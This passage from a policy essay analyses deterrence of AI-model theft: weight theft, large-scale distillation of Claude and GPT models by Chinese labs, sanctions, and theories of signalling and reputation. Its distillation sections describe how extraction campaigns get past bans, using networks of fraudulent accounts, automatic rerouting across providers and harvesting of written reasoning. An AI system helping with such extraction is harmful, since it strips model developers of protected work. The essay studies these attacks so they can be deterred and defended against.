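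Insiders are the other documented route. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which the Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026. The files covered the chips and software Google uses to train and run large models, not the weights of any model.

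There appears to be no publicly known case of a foreign state stealing a frontier lab's weights. The labs may still be easy targets, although one might expect weights worth billions behind weak defences to have attracted a thief by now. A theft may have gone unnoticed. Ladish observes that most of the targets in leaked records of the American NSA's operations never appear in public reports of hacking, and a state that took a model could use it privately for a long time. A lab that did notice might keep quiet, as Brundage suggests, and face no consequences for the theft. Or rival states may not have needed the weights, because distillation gave them enough at much lower risk. The public record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and how much hardening the weights would achieve depends heavily on which one is.

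### What the theft was worth

The best evidence on the returns to industrial espionage comes from East Germany. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, compared records of the information that informants passed to East Germany's foreign intelligence service between 1970 and 1989 with the productivity gap between East and West Germany in each industry. The gap narrowed more in industries where informants supplied more. They estimate that the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been about six percentage points wider without the espionage. A few high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit, and the returns were highest in industries where East German productivity was already close to West Germany's.

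That last finding is uncomfortable for American labs, because Chinese AI developers are close behind them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* puts the average lag at about seven months since 2023. A developer that close already has the engineers and software to use what it steals. But East Germany was a closed economy trying to catch up across whole industries over two decades, and it could hardly have bought the information its spies took. A Chinese company can hire researchers, read published work and download open models, so stolen material adds less to what it could get honestly than it did for East Germany.

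People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation has contributed. The three agencies wrote that it significantly shortened development times and lowered training costs, and they called DeepSeek's publicly quoted $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of the data. An American official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had closed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides might have a point if, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues, the gains are very uneven. A developer with no training process of its own for some skill can improve enormously by distilling data from the leader in that area, but much other distillation is routine processing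 that many models could do.

Anthropic has tested how the kind of data a distiller gets affects the resulting model. Xu Chao, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a model trained on the full written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A model trained only on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. The comparison does not show what either model would have scored without distillation. The gap explains why distillers work so hard to get the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, and why hiding that reasoning reduces V without closing the service to customers.

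US export controls on advanced chips make it slower and more expensive for China to train models independently, so copying someone else's work becomes more valuable. The Reuters review found that distillation was spreading partly for this reason. A former Alibaba engineer explained that a Chinese team can have an American model answer a difficult question once, then train on the answer repeatedly. Anthropic concludes that the controls also limit distillation, because large-scale extraction needs advanced chips. Both effects could be real, since a chip shortage would raise the value of each stolen answer and reduce the number of answers a company can use.

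### What thieves have paid

Most distillers have faced almost no penalty. A Just Security contributor who wants the government to impose sanctions writes that companies that extracted capabilities from American models had suffered no meaningful legal or commercial consequences, and describes their position as high expected benefit and "near-zero expected cost".

The thieves are fairly easy to identify but harder to punish. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and matched Moonshot's activity to the public profiles of its senior staff. But courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as trade secrets, and American prosecutors can do little to people who remain in China, so q is low.

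The Google case shows a different weakness. The courts punished the engineer, while the benefit would have gone to the companies that received the files. Prosecution may well deter an employee who faces years in prison. It also raises c for the foreign organisation, which has to find a more willing employee or pay more, but a government that recruits spies does not face prison itself.

Even a heavy penalty deters theft only if it depends on whether someone steals. The Commerce Department put Z.AI, also called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 because of its work for China's military modernisation. By the middle of 2026, according to the three agencies, the company had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data. The listing had nothing to do with distillation, so it gave Z.AI no reason to stop, and the company had already lost much of what the government could threaten to take away.

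The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 has a similar limitation. It requires licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. That may hurt them badly, but the rule applies whether or not they distil. The proposal in Just Security fits the formula better. It would begin with the Entity List and move on to sanctions, with conditions for reversing each step, such as a verifiable commitment to stop distilling and dismantle the networks of false accounts. The contributor admits that China could retaliate, most damagingly by restricting exports of critical minerals, so L carries a risk for the United States as well. The usual example of a threat that worked is the fall in Chinese commercial hacking after 2014, although its causes are disputed.

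### Does blocking one route send thieves to another?

The calculation so far has compared stealing only with doing nothing, but a state can choose among several ways to steal and will take the one with the best return after costs. Blocking one therefore prevents theft altogether only if no other is worthwhile. Suppose, again with invented figures, that stealing a lab's weights would earn a state $250 million on average and distilling the model would earn it $200 million. If the lab makes its weights impossible to steal, the state will distill the model instead and be only $50 million worse off.

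Distillers have switched quickly. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it, and one reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still extracting data from an older one, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The three agencies describe companies spreading their requests across several providers, with systems that automatically reroute requests when one path is blocked. Switching between accounts, models and providers is easy. Moving from distillation to breaking into a data centre would be a much bigger change and would need people with other skills.

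The distillers continued after being exposed in February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Dmytro Syzov's (2026) summary on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, it describes almost 200 million exchanges in five distillation campaigns, compared with the 16 million reported in February. Anthropic attributed 151 million of the exchanges in the September report to Alibaba, between May and July. The White House had made its own public accusation in April. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which Anthropic had named in February, appear again in the September report.

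The increase may overstate the change in behaviour. Anthropic may have become better at detecting distillation, and the period it covered in September overlaps with the months before the first disclosure. Alibaba was also not among the companies it had accused in February. Even so, exposure without a penalty does not look like an effective deterrent, and it left L roughly unchanged. The largest campaign Anthropic had ever seen began after two rounds of public accusations, so Alibaba's managers had a recent example to consider if they were worried about being named.

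Technical defences have done better. On 12 October, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. It had limited who could edit conversation history and built a system to detect and block extraction attempts. From late September it also charged for requests that the system blocked. In the formula, the first two measures lower p, and the charge raises c for everyone who fails.

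Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the amount of reasoning distillers managed to extract is now 10 to 100 times lower. The headline refers to fewer attacks, but distillers could be sending as many requests as before and getting much less back. Anthropic's published figure measures how well it defeats attacks. To know whether it also deters them, we would need the number of attempts, and whether the same companies have moved to OpenAI, Google or an open model.

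Anthropic expects distillers to move to less protected services, and Zhou notes that it has called on other model providers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences for that reason. Those companies have little incentive to do so, because distillers pay for what they use. Anthropic says that it has given up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning them away. A competitor that leaves its defences alone receives that money and, for now, suffers little of the harm. The three agencies try to address this partly by recommending that companies share information about suspicious accounts. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, which would reduce V for a thief who cannot tell which answers to trust.

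Early signs suggest that distillers have not been able to switch to other sources of data without setbacks. In late November Reuters reported that Z.AI was behind schedule with GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the story as carried by The Business Times, cites one anonymous person familiar with the matter, who said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.AI did not comment. Large training runs are often late for ordinary reasons, and the new chip rule may delay this one further. Still, if Z.AI could have obtained the same data elsewhere at a similar price, the safeguards would have caused little delay.

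In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing and much smaller model and has a new design that the company says matches the performance of models three or four times the size. This is also substitution, of research for copying. Defenders of the labs should hope for this, even though it leaves the United States with a more capable competitor.

Closing off distillation may make intrusion more attractive. While a company could get much of a model's ability by asking it questions, stealing the weights gained a state only the difference between a good copy and the original. If the answers stop being useful, the weights and the research secrets behind them become worth more, and a government that had been content to let its companies distil has more reason to send its intelligence services instead. Nothing in the public record shows that this has happened. But the October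 defences protect the service that Anthropic sells, and by the labs' own accounts a determined state could still get into the systems behind it.

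## Insecurity as a signal: can a company's weak locks show that a state lacks resolve?

Besides a profitable theft, the deterrence model requires officials in the rival state to notice a company's poor security, conclude from it that the United States is unwilling to resist them, and grow bolder as a result. That conclusion would be justified only if poor security at a lab is good evidence that its government lacks resolve.

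### Signals, indices and costly signals

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished two sorts of evidence that governments use to predict each other's behaviour. A signal is a statement or action that a government uses to convey something, such as a promise to defend an ally. A government can easily make such a promise without intending to keep it. An index is evidence that observers believe because the other side could hardly fake it. Jack Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), a profile of his Columbia colleague, explains that an index is either too expensive to fake or too much a part of what the state is. He links signals to what political scientists now call "cheap talk", and indices to "costly signals".

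A government sends a costly signal on purpose, by doing something it would be unwilling to do if it were bluffing. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways to do this. Leaders can sink costs by spending money in advance, for instance by mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by making a commitment that people at home will punish them for abandoning.

Weak security at a lab is not a deliberate signal, since the company would much rather nobody knew about it. If it reveals anything about the government, it does so as an index, and such weakness is hard to fake. Companies set up decoy systems to catch intruders, but a foreign service that has copied a lab's real files has little reason to doubt that the lab is vulnerable.

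An index must also be connected to the quality the observer wants to judge, and observers disagree about such connections. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), an article on how governments judge their adversaries' intentions, gives the example of unrest inside a hostile country. People who believe that leaders start foreign conflicts to distract the public will take the unrest as a warning of aggression, while others will learn nothing from it about foreign policy. Similarly, an official in Beijing who assumes that large American companies follow Washington's instructions might blame a lab's weak security on the government's indifference, while one who thinks they answer mainly to their investors would blame the company.

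Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival thinks the American government is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute about protecting AI. It also believes that labs would be poorly defended 90 per cent of the time under an irresolute government and 80 per cent of the time under a resolute one. Learning that the labs are poorly defended would then raise its estimate that the government is irresolute from 50 per cent to only about 53. If an irresolute government would leave a well-publicised theft unpunished 80 per cent of the time, and a resolute one 20 per cent, a single unpunished theft would on its own raise the estimate from 50 per cent to 80.

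The 80 per cent chance of weak labs under a resolute government is plausible because good security takes years to build. Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could reach RAND's level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with private money. Level 5 would take at least five years, even with government help. Even if the government had started on level 5 in October 2024, when a White House memorandum made protecting American AI a "top-tier intelligence priority", the labs would still be exposed to the most capable states until at least late 2029.

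### What a rival could conclude from a badly defended lab

A lab's poor security has several possible explanations. The government may not value the lab's assets enough to pay for protecting them. The government may value these assets but be unable to make a private company act. The lab may have put speed first because it is only months ahead of its competitors. Or its researchers may have kept the habits of universities, where people publish their work and discuss it freely.

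Of these explanations for weak security, only the government's indifference bears on its resolve. A government's limited power over companies, a company's haste or an open research culture would each make theft easier, but wouldn't make the government less likely to retaliate once it has identified the thief, because it can impose sanctions and bring indictments itself.

Private ownership makes it hard to tell these explanations apart. A foreign service that found an American air base unguarded would know that the government was responsible for guarding it. A frontier lab belongs to its shareholders, who pay for its security, and no law makes the government responsible for guarding it. Gekker and colleagues add that no office in the American government is currently in charge of extending its deterrence policies to AI. So a rival that finds a lab poorly secured cannot easily tell whether Washington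 has decided to leave it that way or has never considered the matter. The same ambiguity makes it easier for Washington to treat a theft from a company as a commercial crime and do little about it without appearing to back down.

Chinese officials also have more direct evidence of how much the United States cares about AI. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, at some cost to American chipmakers. These officials are unlikely to conclude that Washington doesn't care who leads in AI just because one company was slow to secure its model weights.

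Even a correct judgement about a lab might not carry over to the state. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), Jervis asked whether a reputation for resolve belongs to a leader, a regime or a country, and found neither a good theory nor solid evidence to settle the question. Researchers have since looked for answers in statistics on disputes between states. If observers may not apply their opinion of one president to the next, they would need a strong reason to apply their opinion of a company to the government. Jervis did think that if a state had shown little resolve, others would expect it to retreat again in a closely similar situation. That supports the narrow version of the premise, which concerns only further thefts from AI labs, but gives much less support to the broad version, which extends to disputes such as the one over Taiwan.

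The people who know about a lab's security may also not be the people who judge American resolve. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how Britain judged Nazi Germany's intentions, and how the United States judged the Soviet Union's under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Leaders gave great weight to vivid information, such as their impressions from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military hardware, which they were used to counting. If China works similarly, the officers who break into a lab may report it as a good source of technology, while their leaders judge American resolve by summits and trade talks. This is speculative, since Yarhi-Milo did not study China and examined intentions rather than resolve.

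Jervis gives an example of how easily governments fail to ask what their opponent sees. In the 1930s, some British officials argued that a stable economy would do most to deter Hitler, because it showed that Britain could sustain a long war. Winston Churchill wanted a much larger army. Neither side tried as hard as it might have to find out what would deter him. The debate about AI labs has a similar gap. Gekker and colleagues say that research is still needed on how adversaries would perceive different American policies.

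### Resolve without locks, and locks without resolve

Whether weak security shows a lack of resolve is easier to judge when a lab's security and its government's policy differ. A private lab may have poor security while its government threatens sanctions against anyone who steals from it, which was roughly the position of American labs after Scott Bessent's threat of July 2026. A rival can learn from the lab's security that a theft would probably succeed. To judge whether sanctions would follow, it has to look at how the government responded to earlier thefts and what sanctions would cost the United States. The government may be entirely serious about its threat even though the lab is easy to rob.

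West Berlin was an extreme example of a poorly defended place backed by a determined government. It lay deep inside East Germany, and its Western garrison could not have held it for long. Under Soviet pressure in 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress for larger forces, started a civil defence programme and made plans for fallout shelters. Jervis observed that these measures were cheap and barely improved the American military position. They still appear to have made an impression. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis's judgement that the response was rather more than the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had expected. The comparison with a lab is limited, because the Soviet Union could not have taken the city without openly attacking American soldiers, while a state that steals a model can deny it.

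Bessent's threat is a weaker signal than Kennedy's measures. In Fearon's model, leaders who have tied their hands or sunk costs never bluff, because bluffing would hurt them too much. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese company on the Entity List for distillation, and no official seems to have suffered politically for the delay. The threat may have been cheap talk, and a rival would be justified in discounting it because of the government's conduct, regardless of the labs' security.

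Suppose a lab is well defended but its government never responds to theft. Most foreign attempts fail, but occasionally an employee copies valuable files for a foreign company, and Washington does nothing. The rival learns that the penalty for being caught is negligible, and it can apply this to every other American company, including those with worse security. Good security helps the government's reputation a little, because a rival has fewer chances to see Washington do nothing when fewer thefts succeed. But this only hides the lack of resolve, which the next serious theft could expose.

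A government's inaction after a theft is evidence of weak resolve only if the thief thinks the government knows about the theft. A rival can neither exploit nor draw conclusions from a weakness that only a lab's own staff know about. If a foreign service discovers the weakness by breaking in and nobody notices, the lack of a response shows only that American detection is poor. The thief may not be sure whether the government missed the theft or noticed it and chose to say nothing.

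Washington's public accusations in April and September 2026 showed rivals that it knows about distillation. If it continues to impose no penalty, the accusations may therefore do more harm to its reputation for resolve than silence would have done.

Beliefs matter just as much when security improves. If the lab with the secret weakness quietly fixes it, no foreign government changes its mind. It is also hard to prove a lab's strength without revealing how its defences work. Even visible improvements would mainly affect a rival's estimate of whether an attempt would succeed. They would not change the likelihood or severity of punishment. Hardening is a form of denial, while resolve matters mainly to whether a threat of punishment is believable, so a company can greatly improve its security without changing anyone's view of the state.

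### If the government pays for the locks

This argument assumes that companies pay for their own security. Advocates of the deterrence view can reasonably reply that public investment in protecting the labs would be expensive, and that a government that did not value them would be unlikely to make it. Gekker and colleagues propose direct funding or subsidies, secure data centres built to military specifications, and attacks by government hackers to test the labs' defences. They note that partnerships of this kind often run for more than twenty years. A rival that saw Washington make such a commitment would have reason to stop believing that Washington was indifferent.

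Quek's work helps explain how the spending might show resolve. He adds two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's pair. Installment costs are fixed expenses that a state commits to paying in future, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. Reducible costs are expenses that a state pays now and can offset later if it carries out its threat. Civil defence is an example, because shelters reduce the harm a country would suffer in a war without improving its chances of winning. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev received a report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, shortly before he wrote to propose a settlement.

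Protecting a lab would involve sunk costs for construction and installment costs for guards and maintenance. It could also involve reducible costs, since China might retaliate against US sanctions over a theft by attacking American labs and data centres. Well-protected labs would suffer less, so the United States could impose sanctions with less harm to itself, and its threat to do so would be more believable. This is the most direct way better security could strengthen resolve, but it would not help against other forms of retaliation, such as a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals.

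Experiments give the reply mixed support:

- Quek (2020) told 1,707 American adults about a country threatening war over territory and varied how much its signal cost. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more credible only when they were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low.
- Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, found that people to whom he had randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, but that their opponents did not give way as they expected.
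- Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested members of the Israeli parliament. Both of Fearon's kinds of signal raised their estimates of a state's resolve, though by amounts that varied with their views on foreign policy.

The results may be compatible, since opponents can believe that a state is resolute and still refuse to back down. Even the favourable findings probably overstate the effect for AI labs. Quek's participants in 2020 knew that the signal accompanied a threat, and they knew what it had cost on a scale from zero to ten. A rival watching Washington subsidise a data centre would have to infer that the subsidy was connected to punishing thieves. It might instead attribute the money to lobbying by rich companies, or it could reason that a government spends heavily on security when it does not expect to punish anyone.

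If the rival already considers the United States irresolute, a subsidy will be even less persuasive. Jervis expects images to change slowly, and he expects that a state with a reputation for low resolve can repair it only by running an obviously high risk or fighting a conflict in which it suffers serious losses. Spending money on computer security does neither. Jervis calls his proposition plausible but says it lacks empirical evidence.

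Government funding would, however, make the labs' security a much better sign of American resolve than it is now. A rival that found a weakness in a government-protected lab could no longer attribute it to a company's haste. If the rival stole the model's weights despite that protection and Washington did nothing, it would have much stronger grounds for thinking the United States lacks resolve than any theft from a private company gives it today.

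## Does perceived irresolution invite challenges? Evidence from disputes between states

Even if officials in Beijing concluded from unpunished thefts that Washington lacked resolve, they might not act on that conclusion. There is little systematic evidence about how such beliefs affect theft from AI labs. Political scientists have studied the equivalent question about military disputes for decades, though, and they disagree about whether backing down once makes a state more likely to be challenged again.

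The traditional view is that perceived irresolution does invite challenges. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking about deterrence during the Cold War, argued that a state's commitments depend on each other, so that giving way in Asia would lead Moscow to doubt American promises in Europe. President Truman reasoned the same way in 1950, when he said that failing to respond in Korea would be "an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". According to *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015), Schelling's theory won wide acceptance because its logic was clear and its advice strong, and few people had tested it.

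### The sceptics' search for reputations

If Schelling was right, leaders who want to predict what an opponent will do next should look at what it did last time. Three political scientists examined past crises and found little sign that leaders do this.

Ted Hopf's *Peripheral Visions* (1994) examines what Soviet leaders learned from the superpowers' contests in poorer countries between 1965 and 1990, including Soviet gains in places such as Vietnam, Angola and Nicaragua and losses in places such as Ghana and Grenada. Hopf found that Soviet leaders did not infer from American defeats in these contests that Washington would also prove weak in Europe or East Asia, contrary to what Schelling's theory predicts. John Orme, who also studied the Cold War, disagreed. He argued that in several cases Soviet leaders did take a weak American response as evidence that Washington lacked resolve.

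Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) tested deterrence theory against social psychology in three crises before the First World War, over Morocco in 1905, Bosnia-Herzegovina in 1908 and Agadir in 1911. People tend to explain behaviour they dislike by the other person's character, and behaviour they welcome by the circumstances. A government welcomes an adversary's retreat, so it puts the retreat down to the situation and does not count on it happening again. On this theory, a state can earn a reputation for resolve among its adversaries, but not for weakness. If Mercer is right, Chinese officials who got away with a theft would put this down to the trade talks or election distracting Washington at the time, and would expect a different response when the circumstances changed.

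Daryl Press asked whether leaders judge a threat's credibility by the opponent's record of keeping its word or by the present balance of power and the interests at stake. He studied German assessments of Britain and France in 1938 and 1939, then American and British assessments of the Soviet Union in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. German leaders believed Allied threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. Press also did not find American officials predicting Soviet behaviour from Moscow's record of backing down.

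Press's German cases matter especially because Munich is the standard illustration of the deterrence model. The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'* concedes that Hitler said in 1939, "Our enemies are worms. I saw them in Munich." But Press thinks that remark influenced German planning less than assessments of the military balance did.

Press, quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of "Credibility"*, also noticed that, strangely, leaders who ignore an enemy's past actions still assume that the enemy is studying theirs. Scholars broadly agree that leaders care about their reputations. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014), a review of the research, describes them as "often concerned, even obsessed". Either many governments have spent lives and money protecting reputations that do not exist, or the sceptics looked for evidence of them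 in the wrong place.

### What happened to states that backed down

Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo took the second view. They asked which states faced new crises, rather than what leaders said during them. They used a catalogue of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other. Who started it mattered because Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic had found that, among long-standing rivals, states that backed down were more likely to start a later dispute themselves, apparently to repair their image. A count of all disputes would have combined these disputes with challenges from other states.

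They also needed a measure of irresolution that observers would interpret in only one way. A state that fights and loses might look weak or brave. Egypt lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 on the battlefield but gained politically, partly because it had dared to fight a stronger opponent. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore gave a state a bad reputation only if it had yielded in a dispute without using force. This bad-reputation score is 1 in the year after the state yields and falls by 0.1 each year until it reaches zero after a decade, on the assumption that observers learn less about present behaviour from older events.

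The statistical models account for other reasons one state might challenge another, including the two countries' relative and combined strength, how democratic they are, whether they are allies, whether either is a major power, and whether they share a border or lie within 150 miles of each other by sea. They also account for how many disputes the target has been in over the past ten years, because a state that is often in disputes has more chances to yield and more enemies likely to challenge it.

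Before that last adjustment, a state that had yielded the previous year was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. With the adjustment, it was still more than twice as likely. The relationship also held in tests that left out states with no recent disputes, used a different catalogue of crises, or compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times. Many traditional measures of power had larger effects than yielding, but yielding had a slightly larger effect than whether a pair of countries consisted of two full democracies or included a full autocracy.

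Most countries do not challenge most others in a given year, so the risk often stays low even when it doubles. In a hypothetical case where a neighbour had a 1% chance of starting a dispute this year, yielding would raise it to about 2%.

Standing firm had a smaller benefit. A state that had not fought and won in the past decade was 50 per cent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before. This result is more fragile, since it disappears without a control for the number of disputes the target has been in.

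Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo then asked how far a bad reputation spreads, the question that separates the narrow version of the argument about AI labs from the broad one. When they excluded the country that had won the earlier concession, the increase in the risk of a challenge was about 60 per cent, compared with more than 100 per cent with that country included. Countries that were only onlookers seem to learn from other countries' disputes, though less than the countries involved.

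The kind of issue made more difference. A state that yielded in a territorial dispute was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge the next year as one that had not done so for a decade. Yielding on some other issue had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, which was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.067). Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found much the same pattern for disputes about who should govern a country, but not for disputes over policy, possibly because that category covers so many kinds of dispute.

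They also examined whether a new leader gives a country a fresh start, a question Jervis could not answer in 1982. Yielding did as much harm after the leader who yielded had left office as before.

### Why the two camps disagree

General deterrence discourages other states from starting a crisis at all. Once a crisis has begun, general deterrence has failed and the task becomes "immediate deterrence", persuading the adversary to back down (Beardsley and Wilkenfeld 2025). Press and Mercer studied leaders who were already in a crisis. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo expect reputation to show up less clearly at that stage, because leaders have newer information, such as troop movements and the other side's diplomacy.

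They also reject Press's treatment of reputation and interests as competing explanations, because past behaviour is one of the main ways a government learns what its opponent's interests are. If an official concludes from an earlier retreat that the opponent cares little about its colonies, he will simply say in the next crisis that it cares little about them. The archives may then record a judgement about interests that began as a judgement about past conduct.

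The Falklands War is their main example. Argentina had been trying to recover the islands for decades when its military government invaded in 1982, confident that Britain would not fight. The foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, based his view on Britain's record since the Suez crisis of 1956. He thought Britain always ended up negotiating, most recently over Rhodesia, where it had abandoned 600,000 British subjects. Argentine leaders discussed this record before the invasion, but afterwards they talked about how little the islands were worth to Britain. Someone who studied only the weeks between the invasion and the arrival of the British task force would find no direct evidence that Britain's reputation had mattered.

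The case is good evidence, with some qualifications, that a reputation for irresolution can encourage a challenge. The Argentine government also had domestic reasons for wanting a war, although Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo doubt that it would have invaded if it had judged British resolve correctly. It judged that resolve from a series of colonial retreats, which it regarded as the same kind of issue. But Britain did not see the Falklands as just another colony, and it sent a fleet. If the same thing happened with AI, a rival might provoke a serious confrontation by stealing a model that Washington cared about far more than its earlier inaction suggested.

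Saddam Hussein's view of the United States is harder to interpret. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016), an article on the website War on the Rocks, presents him as a leader who judged his opponent by its past. He had watched American forces leave Lebanon after the bombing of 1983, stop short of Baghdad in 1991 and withdraw from Somalia, and he concluded that Americans would not accept the casualties needed to remove him. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, whom the article criticises, agrees that Saddam considered America's past conflicts. But she points out that he resisted even though he believed the United States would attack. By her count, the United States always carried out the threats it made in crises between 1945 and 2007 to force another state to change course. Yet such threats have failed more often than not since the end of the Cold War.

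Another criticism of the sceptics is that they refuted a theory hardly anyone held. In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton (2016) argue that Hopf, Mercer and Press all tested the claim that a state's most recent behaviour determines how others see it everywhere. They write that no serious deterrence theorist has said that past behaviour is the only thing that matters. Critics of the deterrence argument about AI labs would make the same mistake if they attacked only its broad version.

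### Challengers choose their fights

*Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth, 1988) provided some of the earliest statistical support for the importance of reputation. It studied 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third promised to defend the target. The defender's threat was more likely to fail if the defender had earlier backed down in a confrontation with the same challenger, but also if it had bullied that challenger into retreating. Huth's explanation was that a humiliated state resents the outcome and is determined not to retreat again. How the defender had treated other states made no difference.

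If this is right, treating a thief harshly can bring trouble just as leniency can. James Fearon doubted both halves of the finding. In *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), he pointed out that Huth had in effect compared defenders who bullied or gave way with defenders who had never faced that challenger before. When the different ways of handling the previous crisis were compared with each other, their effects did not differ reliably. If they all had the same effect, differences as large as those in the data would still appear about one time in three. Having had a previous crisis at all did matter. The defender's threat failed in about half of the 40 cases with a previous crisis, but in only 2 of the 18 without one.

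Fearon's explanation is that challengers choose which disputes to start. A state that starts a crisis knowing its opponent will probably resist must want something badly, so a threat is unlikely to stop it. A state that is only testing an opponent whose resolve is unclear will back off when it meets a firm response. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) concludes that, once a crisis has started, the most credible threats should be the most likely to fail, even if credible threats are better at preventing crises.

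Fearon found the pattern in crises after 1945. Defenders with nuclear weapons succeeded in 12 of 15 cases, compared with 2 of 9 for defenders without them. He thinks nuclear threats frightened the challengers into retreat in at most one or two of these cases. In his view, challengers rarely confronted a nuclear power over anything it was expected to care about, so most of the crises they did start were cautious probes.

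The same problem affects evidence about AI labs, because thieves choose their targets too. If security improved enough to deter the less determined foreign services, the remaining attempts would come from those that wanted the models most and had prepared best. A higher share of attempts might then succeed, even though the improvements had deterred other services. For this reason, lists of known incidents are a poor guide to deterrence.

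Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo avoid the worst of the problem by counting the disputes that states start each year, including years with none. They also checked their result among states that had all been in at least one recent dispute, which is close to the comparison Fearon wanted. But states do not yield at random. A country may give up a border district because its neighbour is unusually determined to have it, and the same neighbour may return the following year for the next district. The first concession would then precede the second challenge without causing it. That could account for part of the very large territorial effect, but it does not explain why onlookers also became more likely to start a dispute.

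### What yielding actually measures

In her reply, *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Pfundstein Chamberlain questions how Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measure reputation. They define a reputation for resolve as other states' perception of a state's willingness to risk war, but their data record only how disputes ended. To infer perceptions from outcomes, she argues, we have to assume that every government draws the same lesson from a given dispute and applies it in the same way years later. In her reading, the study shows only that states that are good at winning disputes tend to have fewer of them.

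She is right that nobody measured beliefs. Her alternative is less convincing for the main finding, which concerns states that gave in without fighting and holds after allowing for national strength. But the measure of strength combines population, economic output and military resources, so a government that yields because its army is in disarray might look as strong as before in these figures while its neighbours notice the difference. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo accept that observers might infer several things when a state yields. Repeated thefts from AI labs are similarly ambiguous, since they could reflect either opportunity or a judgement about resolve.

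Pfundstein Chamberlain also distinguishes three kinds of resolve: willingness to start military action, to sustain it despite losses, and to inflict violence on the opponent. She thinks that others see the United States as strong in the first and doubtful in the other two, because its power makes starting a limited war so easy. The same distinction would apply to penalties for theft. China might expect Washington to sanction a company that distils American models, but to lift the sanctions once Beijing cut off critical minerals. Repeatedly announcing sanctions would not correct the second expectation.

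Governments may not agree on whether a state yielded. President Obama warned Syria in 2012 against using chemical weapons, and he did not attack after it used them the following year. Some commentators said that his inaction encouraged Russia to invade Ukraine. Harvey and Mitton count the episode as a success for American threats, because Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons to avoid an attack. The Russian foreign policy editor Fyodor Lukyanov said that the crises in Syria and Ukraine were unrelated.

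### When fighting wears down resolve

In *Dovish Reputation Theory* (2022), Joshua Schwartz, now at Carnegie Mellon University, found that backing down harms a state's reputation for resolve, other things being equal. But he argues that a costly war can leave people at home tired of fighting, which makes the state less willing to fight next time. Foreign governments can see this, and the damage to the state's reputation can equal or outweigh what it gained by standing firm. Schwartz used survey experiments on the public and on members of the British Parliament, statistics on party manifestos and military disputes, and case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq War.

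The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026) lists when Schwartz expects this backlash: the aim is to overthrow a government, few direct security interests are at stake, casualties and spending are high, or the war ends in defeat. It applies the theory to the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in early 2026. Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump, expected the war to strengthen deterrence because nobody would doubt that the United States would act. Under Schwartz's theory, the war could weaken deterrence instead, since opinion polls already showed fairly strong opposition at home.

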